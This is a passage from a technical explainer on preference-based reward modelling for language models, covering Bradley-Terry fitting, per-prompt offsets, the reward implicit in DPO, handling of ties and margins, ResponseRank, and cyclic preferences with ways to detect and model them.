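| Other prompt, long | (0, 3) | 1.20 | 0.34 |

The model now assigns the rater's choice a probability of 57%, and the loss has fallen to 0.57. The update has also reversed the model's ranking of two responses to another prompt, although nobody has compared those responses. The reversal is an improvement if raters generally prefer specific answers to long ones, but a mistake if this rater only wanted a short answer to this question. In a real reward model, the features aren't named like this, and training changes both their weights and how the network computes them.

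### Why the scores have to share parameters

In a dataset such as HH-RLHF, each prompt has one pair of responses and one judgement, so the data fail Ford's condition and separate scores for the responses have no finite estimates. A penalty on large scores makes the estimates finite, but every pair gets the same gap because each has one win and no losses. With a penalty of λ = 1, all 86,000 winners would score 0.34 and all 86,000 losers −0.34. These scores would only repeat the labels, so anything more that a reward model learns from such data has to come through its shared parameters.

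Sharing parameters can also make the estimates finite. With fixed features, the likelihood has a maximum at finite weights unless some choice of weights scores at least one winner above its loser and no loser above its winner. A handful of features can't produce such scores in a large dataset with disagreeing raters, but a network big enough to memorise every label can, and its scores can then grow without limit again. Lambert says developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

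*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that reward datasets are far from the setting in which statisticians have justified Bradley-Terry. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs requires the number of comparisons to grow at least as fast as N log N, and the best method the paper cites needs N (log N)³. With fewer than about half of N log N random comparisons, some items are likely to have none. Chatbot Arena easily has enough, with 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. A reward dataset usually has N/2 comparisons for N responses. HH-RLHF has 86,000 comparisons for 172,000 responses, for which N log N is about 2 million.

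Their solution is to treat reward modelling as regression. Sports analysts already do this when they predict the strength of a new team from its players or its budget, and A. Springall published a version of Bradley-Terry with scores that depend linearly on such measurements in 1973. For a language model, the measurements are an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response. Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, and that a neural network learns this function from n comparisons by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. They prove that the error in the predicted probabilities then shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor and the depth of the network, at least as fast as

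n^( −(1 + a)q / ((1 + a)q + d) ).

Here q is the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. The number a, between 0 and 1, is larger if the dataset contains few pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. The theorem also requires training to reach nearly the lowest possible loss. The corresponding bound for the score gaps has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

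Sun and colleagues describe this as the first such bound for neural reward models. However, it can't explain why real ones work. With q = 2, a = 1 and an embedding of 10 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data. With 2,000 dimensions, a realistic size for a language model, it takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as much. If reward models generalise from tens of thousands of comparisons, the true reward must have some simpler structure that the theorem does not assume. It might depend on only a few directions in the embedding.

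The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), adds an account of raters in which each one has a fixed bias for or against each response and always gives the same answer to the same pair. The randomness comes from which rater sees the pair, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. The same formula results if each rater's answers to the same pair vary, so one judgement per pair cannot show which account is correct. But if the biases are fixed, asking the same rater about the same pair again adds no information.

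### An offset for every prompt

Sun and colleagues conclude that the learned reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, however, there is a separate constant for each prompt. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Then

( r(x, y_w) + c(x) ) − ( r(x, y_l) + c(x) ) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l),

so adding c(x) to the reward changes neither the loss nor any predicted preference. The comparisons alone can't show whether a response that scores 5 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. The network does produce a particular offset for each prompt, but it comes from the initial weights and the way the network generalises. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes a related complaint, that such scores give no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response.

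The offset has no effect on the ideal policy. In the formula for π*, it multiplies both the weight of every response to a prompt and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. The offset also has no effect on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to one prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

The offset can still make training much noisier. Suppose a policy chooses between A and B with equal probability, and A scores 1 and B scores 0. A simple policy-gradient method samples one response and changes the log-odds of A by the response's score times the derivative of its log-probability with respect to those log-odds. This derivative is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the change is 0.5 or 0, which averages 0.25. If both scores are higher by 10, the change is 5.5 or −5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0.25 to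 5.25. The method would need 441 times as many samples to get an equally precise average.

To avoid this, reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score that the policy can expect on the prompt. In PPO, a second network, the value function, learns this estimate. It must also learn the offsets, and any error in them adds noise to the updates. Another method samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average score, which removes the offset exactly. Some methods then also divide by the standard deviation of the scores. This puts all prompts on one scale but discards the size of the gaps between scores. With two responses, scores of 5 and 0 become 1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.01 and 0.

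Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of InstructGPT's rewards by a single constant, so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. That sets the overall level but leaves the differences between prompts. A centring penalty works on each prompt separately, by adding a small multiple of

( r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l) )²

to the loss. Scores of 7 and 5 on one prompt then move towards 1 and −1, and scores of −3 and −4 on another move towards 0.5 and −0.5. The gaps need not change, so the penalty doesn't have to compete with the preference loss. But like the penalty on free scores, it gives every compared pair the same average, whatever their quality. If a developer then keeps every response with a positive score as training data, the better of two terrible responses will pass.

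Offsets can also matter in conversations, because a policy's first answer influences the next prompt. If training adds up the rewards over several turns, the policy can increase the total by steering users towards prompts with a high offset. The argument that c(x) cancels assumes that the policy does not influence x.

Labels of absolute quality can let the data determine the offset. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and annotators' labels of good, normal or bad determine which part of the scale it uses. These labels changed the average accuracy on three reward-model benchmarks by between 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points, and lowered it on a fourth by up to 2.4 points. Benchmarks like these mostly test how well a model ranks responses to the same prompt, which the offset doesn't affect, so large gains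 would have been surprising.

### The reward inside DPO

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, depends on the fact that the offset cancels. Its derivation starts from the formula for the ideal policy π*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term is easy to compute, because a language model gives the probability of any response. The second is not, because Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is an offset and drops out of the gap between two responses. Replacing π* with the policy π that is being trained, and putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss, gives the DPO loss:

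L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x) ) )

The implicit reward is β log( π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ). Because the policy's probabilities must add up to one, the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's responses is 1 for every prompt. This fixes the reward's offset on each prompt. It is a convention, like centring, and doesn't make scores on different prompts comparable.

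The strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, β, now determines how far the policy has to move to express a preference. To give y_w a 90% chance of beating y_l, the implicit rewards must differ by log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1, the odds of producing y_w instead of y_l must rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, relative to the starting model. In long responses, this factor is a product over hundreds of tokens, so the average change per token can be small.

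With a single judgement per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β. The loss can approach zero only if the policy's probability of producing y_l does too, so β no longer keeps the policy near the starting model as intended. Sun and colleagues note that Azar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. The loss also stays the same if the probabilities of both responses fall by a factor of ten, which shifts probability to responses that no rater has judged.

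### Does the reward model need Bradley-Terry?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. Best-of-N sampling with such a model picks the same response as it would with the true reward. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model also requires getting the preference probabilities right, which may be harder to learn.

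This argument covers best-of-N but not reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Take three responses that the starting model produces equally often, and let β be 1. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the ideal policy produces the best one 67% of the time. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the ideal policy produces the best one 99.98% of the time.

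The true order can't be observed, so Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels must also mostly agree with the true order. Their theorem requires the model to disagree with fewer than 15% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward models disagreed with about 30% of the choices made by raters whose labels weren't used in training. The raters disagreed with each other almost as often, so the condition isn't met on data like these.

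As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, they propose splitting each comparison into two separate examples. The preferred response gets the label "won" and the other gets "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from one prompt and response, and its log-odds serve as the score s:

L = −log σ( s(x, y_w) ) − log σ( −s(x, y_l) )

The classifier estimates how often a response wins against the opponents it happens to meet. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, and raters compare every pair equally often. Over many comparisons, A wins 80% of the time, B 46% and C 24%. The classifier's scores put the three in the right order, but the gaps between them are too large. The gap between A and B is 1.58 when the true gap is 1.10, and the gap between B and C is 1.00 when the true gap is 0.69. If some responses face stronger opponents than others, even the order can be wrong, as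 it can when counting wins. An advantage of this approach is that it works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including methods based on decision trees, which are hard to train with a loss on score differences.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. Three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised training on demonstrations, generated responses to prompts from the helpful and harmless halves of Anthropic's dataset. Existing "golden" reward models replaced human raters. When two responses' golden scores differed by Δ, the simulated rater chose the better one with probability σ(kΔ). Varying k from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 38% to 5%. The number of comparisons ranged from 5,000 to 40,000. Each reward model they trained was a small network or a set of decision trees on fixed embeddings. It selected the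 response it scored highest out of 500 for each test prompt, and the golden model then scored that response.

The classifiers generally outperformed the Bradley-Terry model. With k = 1, they picked better responses overall, and they did so at every dataset size. Their performance also fell less as the error rate rose. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human data are probably noisier than that, since the agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters suggested an error rate of about 16%.

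The Bradley-Terry assumption was true in every run, because the simulated raters followed the formula exactly, with scores multiplied by k. Something about fitting the model to limited, noisy data must therefore have caused its worse results. Sun and colleagues used one untuned setting for each kind of model throughout, so stronger regularisation might have closed the gap. Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the scores, which suits the classifier because it was designed to get the order right. The networks took frozen embeddings as input, whereas developers usually train the whole language model. The experiments show that a classifier is a serious alternative for choosing among samples, but they don't test it with human raters or in reinforcement learning.

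### Comparing responses to different prompts

The loss also works for two responses to different prompts. If raters make such comparisons, each one adds an edge between the graphs for two prompts. A dataset with 10,000 prompts, each with a connected graph, needs at least 9,999 of these edges to become connected. Once it is connected, only one constant for the whole dataset is undetermined, instead of one for each prompt.

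Sun and colleagues are interested in comparisons between responses to different prompts because raters may label them more accurately. Two responses from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and raters make more mistakes on close pairs. If scores on a prompt vary with standard deviation s, and raters choose correctly with probability σ(kΔ) when two scores differ by Δ, the share of correct labels depends only on ks. It is 67.5% when (ks)² is 1, 72.5% when it is 2 and 84.3% when it is 10. Gaps tend to be larger between responses to different prompts because some prompts get better answers than others. If the average score varies between prompts as much as scores vary within them, the variance of the gap doubles, which raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5% when (ks)² is 1. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across prompts never lowers the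 expected accuracy if the scores on each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape and accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

In their experiments, reward models trained on random pairs from different prompts picked better responses than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the team paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, where comparisons within a prompt often failed to improve the model. It was small when they paired the best response with the worst. Ordinary random pairs differed in quality nearly as little as the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem probably affects real datasets.

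However, more accurate labels are not always more informative. Part of the extra accuracy comes from differences between prompts, which a policy can't use because it has to answer the prompt it gets. The golden model can score any two responses on one scale, but a person may have no clear opinion on whether a good poem is better than a decent explanation of a tax rule. If the golden model learned from comparisons within prompts, as most reward models do, then its offsets between prompts are arbitrary, and the simulated raters' preferences reflect them. The main question the experiments leave open is whether human raters can consistently compare responses to different prompts.

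### Ties, grades and margins

The loss uses only the winner of each comparison, although raters often supply more information than that. The simplest addition is a tie. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended Bradley-Terry by assuming that a rater declares a tie when the felt difference is smaller than some threshold t. For a score gap g, the first response then wins with probability σ(g − t) and loses with probability σ(−g − t), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Davidson proposed another extension in 1970, which keeps the ratio of wins to losses at exp(g). Its probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are proportional to

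exp(g/2), ν and exp(−g/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. Take the earlier example in which one response wins five comparisons, loses one and ties four.

| Treatment of ties | Estimated gap | Win rate if raters had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.61 | 83% |
| Count half a win each | 0.85 | 70% |
| Rao-Kupper | 1.10 | 75% |
| Davidson | 1.61 | 83% |

For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same answer as dropping the ties, because the ties can't determine both ν and the gap. In a preference dataset, all pairs would share one value of ν, so ties would provide information about the gaps. At ν = 1, a third of comparisons end in a tie when the two responses have equal scores, but only 8% do when the scores differ by 5. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together, whereas a dataset without ties contains only labels that push them apart.

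Some raters also state how much better the preferred response is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. If the responses have ratings of 5 and 2, for example, the margin could be 3. When the gap between their scores is 1, the push on the scores is then 0.88, compared with 0.27 without the margin, so training moves the scores of clearly different responses further apart. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its improvements diminish with scaling.

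The margin has the same place in this formula as Rao and Kupper's threshold, and σ(g − m) is the probability that the felt difference exceeds m. But a rater who calls a response slightly better is also reporting that the difference is not large. The margin loss ignores this and never pulls two scores together, however weak the preference. A model with an upper and a lower threshold for each grade would pull them together when the gap was too large for the grade. If "slightly better" meant a felt difference between 0 and 1.5, the label would be most probable at a gap of 0.75, and the loss would increase as the gap grew beyond that.

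### Ranking comparisons by strength

Even without an explicit grade, there may be indirect evidence of how strong a preference is. People often decide faster when one option is clearly better, and several raters are more likely to agree. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses such signals to train reward models. Knowing how strong preferences are helps predict comparisons that nobody has made. If raters strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C.

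The signals are hard to compare across people, because a slow reader takes a long time over every pair. ResponseRank therefore sorts the comparisons into groups, for instance by rater, and ranks them by strength only within each group. The quantity being ranked is each comparison's score gap, winner minus loser. A fixed anchor with a value of 0 goes at the bottom of each ranking, because every winner should score higher than its loser. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of this ranking.

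With one comparison in a group, the probability is exp(g)/(exp(g) + 1) = σ(g), the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Now suppose a rater makes two choices, one quickly and one slowly, and the model's gaps are 1.7 for the quick choice and 0.5 for the slow one. The probability of the ranking is

e^1.7/(e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42.

If the gaps were swapped, it would be 0.17. Bradley-Terry gives the two choices a joint probability of 0.53 in both cases, so it can't use the difference in speed. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't need a formula to convert seconds into score gaps. However, the gaps in larger groups no longer have to match the log-odds of winning.

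In tests with synthetic data and simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. It also predicted the sizes of the gaps more accurately. Kaufmann and colleagues measured this by correlating true and predicted gap sizes over random pairs, which doesn't depend on whether the predicted order is right.

The results with real raters depended on the signal used to rank comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four judgements of each pair. They tested the models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, using 30 random splits of the data. Ranking comparisons by how far the four raters agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry's accuracy. Using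 raters' own statements of strength, slight or clear, raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times, the signal that motivated the method, performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

Some of the improvement on MultiPref's own test data came from the form of the loss. Even random strength rankings beat Bradley-Terry there after the same number of passes through the data, but the benefit didn't carry over to RewardBench 2. Measuring agreement between raters also takes four judgements per pair, and ordinary Bradley-Terry can use those judgements too. If three of four raters prefer A, training on all four votes pulls the gap between the two responses' scores towards log 3 instead of pushing it towards infinity. The main comparison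 doesn't include a reward model trained this way, so it's unclear how much the ranking adds beyond keeping every vote.

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies in four simulated control tasks, using differences in true reward as the strength signal. The policies generally improved, but with only five runs per setting, the improvements were often within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues haven't yet used ResponseRank to train a language model's policy. The method also discards ties, although a tie is direct evidence that a gap is small.

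## Cyclic preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce

A reward model of the usual kind gives each response one score, and this rules out some patterns of preference whatever the scores are. Because the log-odds under Bradley-Terry are score gaps, they cancel round any loop:

(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0.

With p_AB for the probability that A beats B, this is the earlier rule that both directions round a loop are equally likely:

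p_AB · p_BC · p_CA = p_BA · p_CB · p_AC.

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) connects this to Kolmogorov's loop criterion, a test of whether a random walk behaves the same way forwards and backwards.

Fang and colleagues note that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 win rates, but a score model has only n − 1 gaps to set them with. Three responses have three win rates and two gaps, so the win rates must satisfy one loop condition for a score model to reproduce them. Nine responses have 36 win rates and 8 gaps, which means 28 independent conditions. Where the comparison graph has no loops, as in HH-RLHF, there are no such conditions.

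### Three ways to break the condition

The condition can fail in different ways, some much more harmful than others. The table gives one example of each, with the win rates that Bradley-Terry fits if raters compare every pair equally often.

| Pattern | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log-odds round the loop | Fitted win rates, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
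| Order with a weak long-range preference | 80% | 80% | 60% | 2.37 | 64%, 64%, 76% |
| Order with log-odds that don't add | 75% | 75% | 80% | 0.81 | 70%, 70%, 85% |

As in rock, paper, scissors, each response in the cycle beats one rival and loses to the other, so any ranking disagrees with most raters on at least one pair. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, even though raters clearly preferred one response in each pair.

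A single rater can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Suppose responses A, B and C rank in that order on accuracy, in the order B, C, A on brevity, and in the order C, A, B on tone. A rater who picks whichever response is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) makes the general point that judging by several criteria can produce cycles, and that cycles need not be errors. Pooling the preferences of raters who disagree can also produce cycles.

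In the table's middle row, the majorities agree on the order A, B, C. What fails is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that

if p_AB ≥ 1/2 and p_BC ≥ 1/2, then p_AC ≥ max(p_AB, p_BC).

Here A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Fang and colleagues point out that the property holds for a family of models based on score gaps, including Thurstone's, so replacing the logistic curve with the normal one would not help. The fitted model ranks the responses correctly but assigns its highest win probability to A over C, the pair on which raters are most divided. Near-duplicate responses, like the earlier pair that differed only in a spelling mistake, violate the property in the same way.

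The last row satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model. If A is preferred to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time, the model predicts that A is preferred to C 90% of the time. A curve that levels off sooner than the logistic would reproduce all three rates from evenly spaced scores. The formula Christiano and colleagues used, which allows for random answers, is one such curve.

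The loop sum measures how far the preferences are from fitting a Bradley-Terry model, not whether a consistent order exists. It is nearly as large for the middle row as for the cycle, so it can't be used alone to distinguish these cases.

### What a fitted model recovers

Training on preferences that break the condition still produces scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they mean by starting from the dataset and not from an assumed true score. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. They show that Bradley-Terry can represent the preferences in the data exactly if, and only if, there is a positive function h such that

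P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that raters compare. The function h is the strength γ under another name. If we multiply these ratios round a loop, every h cancels and the product is 1, which is the loop condition again.

Some ways of building a dataset guarantee this. Suppose that for each prompt the winner comes from one distribution, p₊(y | x), and the loser comes independently from another, p₋(y | x). The ratio above then factorises, and the score is

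r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

For example, a developer might pair responses from a strong model with responses from a weak model and always label the strong model's response as the winner. Suppose the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the weak model writes them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. A record in which A beats C has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and one in which C beats A has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the odds for A against C are 15 to 1. This equals the product of the odds for A against B, which are 3 to 1, and the odds for B against C, which are 5 to 1.

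These data follow Bradley-Terry perfectly, although nobody has judged the responses. The score measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, and Pukdee and colleagues remark that it resembles the implicit reward in DPO. A good fit to a dataset built this way therefore gives no evidence about whether people's preferences are free of cycles. The theorem also has a weaker converse. Any set of Bradley-Terry win rates matches some dataset with independent winners and losers, but a developer's actual dataset may pair responses quite differently.

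When no scores fit exactly, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model in a particular sense. Take one pair, and let q be the rate at which raters prefer the first response and p the rate that the model predicts. The average loss on that pair is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This equals the entropy of the raters' choice, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ),

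which is zero only when p = q. Averaged over the dataset, the loss is a constant plus the sum of these divergences, each multiplied by the share of comparisons that its pair receives. If some scores make every divergence zero, those shares don't matter. Otherwise the model has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and it favours the pairs that raters compare most.

The choice of pairs can therefore change the ranking, even when the majority preferences form a consistent order. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, so that a majority prefers A to each of the others. The table shows the Bradley-Terry fit for two ways of dividing 300 comparisons among the pairs, assuming that the results match these rates exactly.

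| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | Fitted ranking | Fitted rate of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | B, A, C | 43% |
| 240, 30, 30 | A, B, C | 53% |

If each pair is compared equally often, B ranks first because it beats C so often. If most of the comparisons are between A and B, A ranks above B because most raters prefer it. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the analyst more certain of whichever ranking those proportions had produced. Which ranking is right is also debatable, since most raters prefer A to B, but B's average win rate against A and C is higher than A's against B and C.

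A sparse graph can produce the wrong ranking even when raters satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the better response always wins 75% of the time. If raters compare only A with D, C with D, and B with C, the fitted score for A is 1.10 above D's, but the score for B is 2.20 above D's, so the model wrongly ranks B first. The same number of judgements would have given the correct ranking if raters had compared neighbours in the true order.

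Estimation methods that agree when the Bradley-Terry model is true can also rank responses differently when it is slightly false. Makur and Singh construct win rates for which random-walk scores, like those of RankCentrality, put one response above another that has a higher average win rate. With n responses, a departure from Bradley-Terry of order 1/√n on their measure is enough to cause this. On evenly covered data, maximum likelihood ranks responses by their total wins, so it could not make the same reversal.

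### Separating the scores from the cycles

Jiang and colleagues give a way to measure how much of a set of comparisons scores can explain. They attach a number Y_ij to each edge, such as the log-odds of i beating j, with the opposite sign in the opposite direction. They then choose the scores that minimise

Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²,

where w_ij is the number of comparisons. The differences between the fitted scores form one part of the data. What remains, R_ij = Y_ij − (s_i − s_j), satisfies Σⱼ w_ij R_ij = 0 for every response i. The remainder therefore favours no response overall and can only circulate round loops. The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their weighted sums of squares add up to that of the original data. This is a Hodge decomposition, named after a theory in geometry that splits a flow into similar parts.

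If raters have compared all pairs and every edge has the same weight, the formula for the scores is simple:

s_i = (1/n) Σⱼ Y_ij.

For the running example with all three pairs compared, equal weights give scores of 0.73 for A, −0.14 for B and −0.60 for C.

| Edge | Observed log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| B over C | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
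| C over A | −1.10 | −1.33 | 0.23 |
| Sum round the loop | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The remainder is the loop sum divided equally among the three edges. It accounts for 5.5% of the sum of squares, and the scores account for the rest. The score gaps differ slightly from the maximum likelihood gaps because least squares on log-odds measures misfit differently. In the first table, the cyclic share is 100% for the cycle, 47% for the order with a weak long-range preference, and 5% for the pattern whose log-odds don't add.

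In larger graphs, the remainder splits further into inconsistencies on triangles and inconsistencies that appear only on longer loops. For example, six responses in a ring, each compared only with its two neighbours, contain no triangles, but the log-odds around the ring may still not sum to zero. If raters have compared every pair, there are no inconsistencies of the second kind, so checking the triangles is enough to detect any inconsistency.

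Jiang and colleagues suggest that when most of the inconsistency lies on triangles, the ranking is reliable for items far apart but not for items close together. That doesn't follow if every pair has been compared, because a triangle can then include both the best and the worst response. An analyst would have to check which triangles have the large sums.

The method also needs more judgements per pair than most preference datasets have. A pair with a single judgement has a win rate of 0 or 100%, so its log-odds are infinite. Jiang and colleagues allow other edge values, including the difference between the two responses' shares of wins, which stays finite. But one judgement per edge still isn't enough to distinguish a real cycle from one that arose by chance.

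### Accidents and real cycles

If three responses are equally good and raters judge each pair once, two of the eight possible results are circles, so a quarter of such triangles will look cyclic by chance. For a rater who has judged every pair of n responses once, Jiang and colleagues quote a formula by Kendall and Smith that counts the circular triangles from wins and losses alone:

N = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) Σ (wins_i − losses_i)².

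Nine responses form 84 triangles, of which at most 30 can be circular. A rater who answered by tossing a coin would produce 21 circular triangles on average. A count well below 21 is evidence that the rater has some order in mind, but the few that remain could come from a real cycle in the rater's preferences or from errors on close comparisons.

Repeated comparisons can distinguish a real cycle from sampling noise. The variance of a triangle's loop sum is roughly the sum of its three log-odds' variances (the electrical resistances described earlier). In the running example, the loop sum is 0.69 and its standard error is 2.04, so the eleven judgements are no evidence of a cycle. If each response beat the next 60% of the time, the loop sum would reach twice its standard error, enough to detect the cycle, after about 34 comparisons of each pair, or about 100 judgements of three responses to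 one prompt.

Makur and Singh describe another check, which relies on Bradley-Terry making both directions around a loop equally likely. Their procedure starts at a random response and repeatedly moves to one that beat the current response, until it returns to the start. It then reverses the results along that loop. If Bradley-Terry is true, the data should look much the same after many such reversals. If the original data fit the model much worse than the altered versions do, the poor fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

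### How often cycles occur

The best-known datasets of human preferences lack cycles because of how people collected the data, so they provide little evidence about whether human preferences are cyclic. HH-RLHF's graph has no loops, and neither InstructGPT's rankings nor the vote-based comparisons in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset can contain a cycle, even if people would have produced one by judging the pairs separately.

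Evidence from psychology shows that people's preferences can form cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive preferences, and Jiang and colleagues say that social scientists have observed inconsistent judgements in individuals as well as groups. These findings don't measure how often cycles occur when people compare a language model's answers.

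Cycles in preference data are also hard to interpret, because win rates can be cyclic even when the rater never holds a cyclic preference. Suppose the rater from the earlier example, who cares about accuracy, brevity and tone, attends to just one of them in each comparison, chosen at random. Each judgement then follows a consistent order, but over many judgements A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

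Language models used as judges can add more cycles. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model which reads two responses together may change its verdict when their order is swapped. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect, they say, but the output still depends heavily on order. Suppose a judge picks the first response 65% of the time, regardless of content. If it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 65% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this kind of cycle.

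Formal tests provide the most direct evidence, though they concern whole language models and not single responses. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether any set of scores could have produced a dataset, given a particular curve from score gaps to win rates. They fit the scores on half of the comparisons and check them on the other half. If one response wins W of k held-out comparisons against another and the fitted rate is f, that pair contributes

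W(W − 1)/( k(k − 1) ) − 2fW/k + f².

For fixed f, the average value of this expression is the square of the true error in the win rate. The squared observed error, (W/k − f)², would be too large on average because it also includes sampling noise. With k = 10 and a true rate of 50%, it would average 0.025 even if the model were exactly right. The test adds up the contributions and compares the total with the 95th percentile of totals from simulated data that follow the model.

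Makur and Singh applied this test to many random splits of Chatbot Arena votes, starting with the five models that appeared most often and going up to 21. With few models, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both fitted well, and only about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold, compared with about 60% for 21 models. They suggest that groups of about nine models are small enough for accurate scores.

The result shows that one score per model doesn't quite describe the votes, but it doesn't show that cycles are the reason. Any of the three failures above would raise the total. Makur and Singh treat a comparison with model i shown first as different from one with model j shown first, so a tendency to favour one position would count against the score model even if the models had a perfect order. The splits all reuse the same votes, so 60% is not the probability that the score model is false. Tests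 on larger groups can also detect smaller errors. For evenly covered data, the smallest typical error that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), with n models and k comparisons per pair.

### Models that allow cycles

A network that takes both responses as input and predicts which one raters prefer can represent cycles. It needs no scores, but it has to run at least once for every pair. For eight responses, that is at least 28 runs, compared with 8 for a model that scores each response separately.

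Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this cost by giving each response a vector. In the simplest version, response i has two coordinates, (a_i, b_i), and the log-odds of i beating j are

a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the log-odds, so the order of presentation can't affect the predicted preference. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the vectors vary in direction, the formula can represent a cycle. For example, three vectors of length 1, placed 120 degrees apart, give log-odds of 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which corresponds to a 70% win rate in each comparison.

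The full model adds up several such terms, each with its own pair of coordinates, and another part of the network weights each term according to the prompt. The network still processes each response only once, and combining the vectors takes little computation. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough coordinates the model can reproduce any table of log-odds for a finite set of responses.

This flexibility also makes overfitting the vector model's main statistical risk. In the running example, two coordinates per response are enough to reproduce all three observed win rates, including a loop sum that is only a third of its standard error. A Bradley-Terry model has to treat that nonzero loop sum as noise, but the vector model can learn it as a preference, and a small dataset would not reveal the mistake.

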